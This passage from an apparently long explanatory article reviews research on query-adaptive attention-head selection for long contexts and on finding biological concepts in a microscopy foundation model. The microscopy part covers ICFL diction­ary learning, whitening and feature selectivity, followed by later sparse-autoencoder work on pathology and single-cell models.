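The paper does not show that QAdA makes a model run faster. A fixed list also saves memory, because the model can discard the distant keys and values of local heads, while QAdA has to keep them in case a later token needs them. Donhauser and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a workshop on sparsity in language models at ICLR 2025.

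### Research on long-context heads in 2026

Later work supports the idea that attention heads change roles from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads that copy a hidden piece of information from a long text. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads did this at a typical step, but 238 of 1,024 did it at least once. Disabling the heads active at each step harmed retrieval far more than disabling the same number from a fixed list.

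Lin and colleagues' averages suggest that long fixed lists include most of the active heads, although they conclude that even long lists miss most of them. They measure overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, this cannot exceed about 0.13, and they report 0.12, so nearly all the active heads must be on the list at a typical step. Most likely, there is a fairly stable pool of heads that can retrieve distant text, and only a few of them do so at any moment.

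Two other papers are consistent with a stable pool. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that only a few retrieval-like heads are indispensable for long texts. *Revealing Long-context Potential of Attention Heads via Frequency Kernels*, from ICML 2026, estimates a head's long-context ability from its parameters alone. The size of the pool may depend on the model's design. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) found that among models of the same size, those with fewer, wider heads had a larger share of retrieval heads and retrieved better from long texts.

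The most direct outside test of QAdA gave weaker results. In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) searched for the best set of heads to restrict to a nearby window in four Qwen3 models. With half the heads restricted, their method scored 78 to 94 on finding hidden facts, while QAdA scored 60 to 76. But they used QAdA to make a fixed ranking of heads, so it could no longer decide separately for each token. Their result shows that QAdA is a poor way to choose a permanent set of local heads, but they did not test how well the original version would do on these models.

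## Finding biological concepts in microscopy models

Both of Donhauser's microscopy papers appeared at ICML in 2025. *ViTally Consistent* describes the cell model, and the dictionary learning paper describes a search for biological concepts in that model's representations.

### The model and its middle layers

The model in *ViTally Consistent* is a masked autoencoder. It learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images from the visible parts, so the images don't need labels. Each image has six channels instead of a photograph's usual three, because biologists stain different parts of the cell with different dyes.

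Switching off a gene often makes no visible difference, so a random sample of images would mostly show normal-looking cells. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues used two earlier models to find the perturbations with a consistent visible effect and kept only the images of those, which cut their collection from 93 million images to 16 million. They then trained the model on more than 8 billion crops of these images. This took 256 high-end graphics processors over a week.

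Researchers usually take representations from a model's last layer. In a masked autoencoder that may be a poor choice, since the last layers probably specialize in reconstructing pixels. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues used linear probes to compare the layers. These are classifiers that use only weighted sums of the numbers in a representation. If a probe can identify which gene the experimenters silenced, the representation must contain that information in an accessible form. Probes also take little compute, whereas processing the whole-genome images for a single layer took 4,000 processor-hours.

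The best representations came from layer 38 of 48. A probe on that layer identified which of 1,138 genes had been silenced, or that the cells were untreated, with a balanced accuracy of 51%, a measure that gives every class equal weight. That is 8.5% higher than at the model's last layer and 60% higher than at the last layer of the best earlier model.

Other gains were smaller than the paper's headline 60%. One benchmark measures how many of 145,447 known relationships between genes show up as unusually similar or dissimilar representations. For the new model, 45.4% did, compared with 44.4% for the earlier model and 34.2% for a small untrained network. Using layer 38 instead of the last layer made no difference on this benchmark, but it raised the score for similarity between repeats of the same experiment from 0.60 to 0.63. The earlier model scored 0.52.

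### Representations as sums of a few directions

Comparing representations shows that two perturbations have similar effects, but not what the effects are. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser and colleagues tried to recover this missing information by writing each representation x as a sum:

x ≈ Wz = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_M W_M.

Here x is a list of 1,664 numbers that summarizes one crop. Each column W_m of the matrix W is a feature direction, also a list of 1,664 numbers, and the feature z_m is how strongly that direction is present. The researchers used M = 8,192 directions and allowed at most 100 non-zero features per crop. Sparse dictionary learning is like working out a restaurant's menu from its bills, when the menu may list hundreds of dishes but each table orders only a few.

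In the theory papers on sparse signals, the possible ingredients were known in advance, but here the algorithm has to learn them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept, such as long, thin cells. This relies on the superposition hypothesis, that a network can encode more concepts than it has numbers to represent them because only a few concepts apply to any one input.

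The usual tool is a TopK sparse autoencoder. It uses a set of weights to score every direction, keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. It then multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights and the directions to make the sum as close as possible to x.

### Choosing directions in rounds

Donhauser and colleagues proposed an alternative, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL). For each representation, it works as follows:

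1. Pick the L directions that have the largest inner products with x.
2. Find the weights on these L directions that bring their sum closest to x.
3. Subtract that sum from x, and repeat the first two steps on the remainder until there have been J rounds.
4. Add up the weights from all rounds to get the features z.

After processing a batch of representations, ICFL holds the features fixed and adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the remaining error. The researchers used L = 5 and J = 20, which gives the limit of 100 features. Every 100 training steps, they replaced one direction in each nearly identical pair with a random direction.

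A small example shows why the rounds help. Suppose x = (3, 1, 0) and the three directions are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and C = (0, 1, 0). Their inner products with x are 3, 2.4 and 1. Picking the top two at once gives A and B, which both have a zero in the second place, so no weighted sum of them can produce the 1 in x. Their best fit is (3, 0, 0).

If we instead pick one direction at a time, the first pick is A, with a weight of 3, and subtracting 3A leaves (0, 1, 0). The inner products with this remainder are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so the second pick is C and the fit is exact. B scored well at first only because it overlaps with A. A real TopK autoencoder can partly avoid this mistake, because its scoring weights can differ from the directions themselves.

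Picking directions one at a time comes from matching pursuit, a 1993 signal-processing algorithm that uses a fixed set of directions. ICFL picks five at a time to reduce computation, so it can still make the mistake in the example within a round, but later rounds can correct it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which appeared some months after the first ICFL preprint, introduces an autoencoder that does pick one at a time. The paper argues that this suits concepts nested inside broader ones, and reports that the autoencoder recovered such structure better than existing sparse autoencoders on artificial data. This gives some independent support to choosing features in sequence, though not to ICFL's particular version.

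### Removing ordinary variation

Cells differ a great deal even when nobody has perturbed them, for instance because they are at different stages of dividing. A method that minimizes reconstruction error will spend most of its directions on these large, uninteresting differences. Donhauser and colleagues therefore first transformed the representations with

T(x) = A(x − μ),

where μ is the average representation of unperturbed cells. They chose the matrix A so that, after the transformation, unperturbed cells vary equally in every direction and the variations are uncorrelated. Statisticians call this whitening.

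Suppose unperturbed cells have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and that switching off a gene shifts the representation by 1 along both. Whitening divides by the standard deviations, so the shifts become 0.1 and 2. The second shift now dominates because it is large relative to the variation among unperturbed cells. The only labels the method needs are those identifying the unperturbed cells.

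Whitening made the representations harder to reconstruct from a few directions, but the reconstructions kept clearly more of the biological signal. Increasing the number of active features helped less. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) also found that whitening alone often improved the detection of perturbations. Its experiments used OpenPhenom, a much smaller microscopy model whose weights Recursion has released.

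### How much biology the features keep

To measure what the sparse sums lose, the researchers trained linear probes on the original representations and on the reconstructions for five tasks. In every task except the batch task, the training and test images came from different experiments. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the original representations. It also gives the February 2025 preprint's counts of ICFL features whose selectivity exceeds each of three thresholds.

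| Task | Classes | Probe accuracy | Features above 0.5 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 73 | 455 | 928 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 11 | 77 | 243 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 0 | 141 | 681 |
| Gene knocked out with CRISPR | 5 | 94.6% | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Functional group of the knocked-out gene | 39 | 32.1% | 0 | 37 | 166 |

ICFL's reconstructions kept nearly all of the signal for cell types, batches and the five CRISPR knockouts, which the researchers had chosen for their strong effects. Accuracy dropped significantly on the siRNA and gene-group tasks, which involve subtler changes. Donhauser and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the dictionary learning, the size of the model or the way the model encodes subtle changes. A larger model improved accuracy both before and after reconstruction.

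TopK and ICFL reconstructions gave about the same probe accuracy, so the case for ICFL depends on other measures. One is the number of dead features, meaning features that are almost never active. With whitening, 8,026 of TopK's 8,192 features were dead by the end of training, compared with 341 for ICFL. Without whitening, the numbers were 7,640 and 55. ICFL has fewer dead features because it has no separate scoring weights that can stop selecting a direction. It picks any direction that matches some remainder well enough, so that direction continues to be updated.

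With whitening, TopK had only 166 working features left. If it used all 100 features allowed per crop, each working feature was active on about 60% of crops on average, which is far too often for a specific concept. For ICFL, the average is at most about 1.3%. Yet TopK's 166 features evidently kept most of the information the probes needed, so probe accuracy on reconstructions is weak evidence that individual features mean anything.

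The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TopK. Other researchers add a term to the training error to revive dead features, and it is unclear from the paper whether the TopK baseline included one. *CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used a similar remedy in a sparse autoencoder for blood cells and cut the share of dead features from 92% to 57%. Donhauser and colleagues also report that TopK training was unstable on whitened data.

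### How specific the features are

A feature's selectivity for a label is the share of images with that label on which the feature is active, minus the share of other images on which it is active. A feature active on 30% of images of one knockout and 5% of the rest has a selectivity of 0.25. ICFL's features consistently scored higher than TopK's. With the larger model, ICFL's scores rose while TopK's fell.

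Even so, no feature reached 0.5 for any genetic perturbation, while 11 did for experimental batches. Some of the most specific features therefore reflect differences between laboratory runs, which biologists would rather ignore. The paper also doesn't compare its results with those for randomly shuffled labels, which would show how many features pass the lower thresholds by chance.

A probe can identify the five CRISPR knockouts with 94.6% accuracy, but only two features have a selectivity above 0.2. The information seems to be spread over many features rather than captured by one feature per gene. Part of the gap may arise because the probes used averages over 36 crops, while the selectivity scores used a single crop.

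Donhauser and colleagues also compared ICFL with CellProfiler, a widely used program that measures cell properties chosen by experts. They took 964 CellProfiler features and, to match ICFL, counted only the most extreme values as active, about 100 per image. On a subset of the siRNA images, they report that ICFL's features were almost as selective as CellProfiler's. But CellProfiler did best with about 300 active features, so the limit of 100 put it at a disadvantage. On the preprint's plot of the best score for each gene, the CellProfiler axis runs to about 0.7 and the ICFL axis only to about 0.4, so CellProfiler's features were probably well ahead for the most distinctive genes.

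The genes' best scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.71. The researchers take this as a sign that ICFL finds patterns similar to CellProfiler's, but it could also mean that some genes change cells more than others and are easier for any method to detect.

### Looking at single cells

To see what a feature responds to, the researchers compared its direction with the representation of each 8 × 8 pixel patch and made a heatmap of the similarities. One example was a perturbation of ALG-3, a gene whose protein works in the endoplasmic reticulum, a compartment of the cell. Consistent with this, the heatmap correlated more strongly with the stain for the endoplasmic reticulum (0.63) than with the stain for actin, which forms part of the cell's skeleton (0.16).

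Other heatmaps were harder to interpret. For TSC-2, which helps control cell size, the correlation with the membrane stain was −0.71, so the feature matched places without membrane. For PLK-1 and TMED-2, the brightest areas were the empty spaces between cells. These features may largely reflect how crowded the cells are, which many perturbations could change.

The most detailed test used one feature linked to knockouts of adherens junction genes, whose proteins help cells stick together. Without these proteins, cells become small, round and isolated. CRISPR does not work in every cell, so an image usually contains some flat, spread-out cells that appear unaffected. An expert labelled 124 cells in five images, 93 as affected and 31 as unaffected. The heatmap was dark over 27 of the 31 unaffected cells and bright over all the affected ones.

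This result is encouraging because nobody had trained the model or the dictionary to separate the two kinds of cell. But the sample was only 31 cells, so a match rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 95%. The researchers chose a feature that already had a clear interpretation and took the images from among those that matched it most strongly. The expert judged the cells by their shape, so the labels don't confirm that the gene was still working in the unaffected ones. The feature also matched the empty background as strongly as it matched the affected cells, so it may detect the absence of spread-out cells more than the presence of damaged ones.

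It is unclear whether the model itself uses these directions. The part of the model that reconstructs the image receives only 512 numbers computed from each representation, so some of the representation plays no direct role in the reconstruction. Probes on this unused part did as well as probes on the whole representation, while probes on the part that is passed on did worse than probes on a random selection of the same size. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the model keeps abstract information for its internal processing. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly by changing a feature inside the model and observing the effect.

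### Interpretability as a tool for discovery

Donhauser and colleagues study the inside of a model to learn about cells, whereas many researchers do so to check or explain the model's behaviour. They reason that if a model can detect differences that human experts struggle to see, understanding the model could reveal what those differences are. In their impact statement, they write that reliably working out how perturbations act on cells would dramatically improve understanding of cell biology. They add that this will require more reliable interpretability methods, and call their paper exploratory. They also hope that others will try ICFL on text.

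The clearest features in the paper match what biologists already knew, and the paper reports no new biological finding that an experiment confirmed. Neither microscopy paper's impact statement addresses AI safety; Kenyon-Dean and colleagues mention safety only in connection with testing new drugs.

### Later work on cells and tissue

Medical researchers have since taken similar methods closer to practical use, mostly with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Dasdelen and colleagues trained one on about 42,000 images of single blood cells. They counted how often each feature was active in a person's cells and used the counts to classify the person as a healthy donor or as having one of four subtypes of leukaemia. The method scored 0.83 out of 1, about the same as an earlier deep learning system. Specialists agreed that 32 of the 50 features most associated with one subtype were specific to it, but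 they agreed on only 10 of the 50 for another subtype. A feature can evidently help predict a disease without matching anything a specialist recognizes.

Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) applied a TopK autoencoder to more than 120 million patches of tissue from 32 types of cancer in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. Their system, PICASSO, activates only 30 features per patch, and about 10,000 of its 40,960 features are active on more than 0.1% of patches. Since the method can learn a large dictionary of active features on other data, TopK's collapse to 166 features on microscopy data may have been partly due to that data or the training setup.

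In PICASSO, Kim and colleagues also switched off features to test their causal effect on a classifier that used the representations. Removing the five most influential features changed the prediction to normal in over 80% of the images the classifier had marked as tumours. In another test, they deliberately trained a classifier on data in which folded tissue was a sign of normal samples. It found only 61% of tumours in data where the folds appeared on tumours instead. Switching off the features for folds raised this to 95% without retraining.

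Kim and colleagues also report that two features that helped to predict mutations in the gene EGFR in lung cancer showed tumour cells bulging into the hollow centres of glands, which pathologists had not previously linked to the mutation. The correlations are modest (0.19 and 0.33 across 530 patients), and they say that the association still needs independent clinical validation. Two other projects have similar aims. *SCALE* (2026) uses sparse features from 141 million tissue images to explore which changes in tissue would alter a model's prediction. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to generate hypotheses about tissue and disease automatically.

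Work on models of gene activity is a reason for caution. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, and matched 29% to 59% of their features to known biology. But the features had a specificity of only 6.2% in tests with perturbed genes. The paper concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which genes control which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off features in the same two models and compared the effects with real gene-silencing experiments. The direction of the effect was right 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

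The microscopy model may do better because its training images show cells after real perturbations. But most of the evidence in Donhauser and colleagues' paper is that the features match known biology, and this kind of evidence proved misleading for the gene activity models. A stronger test would use the features to predict the effect of a perturbation absent from the training data, and then run the experiment.
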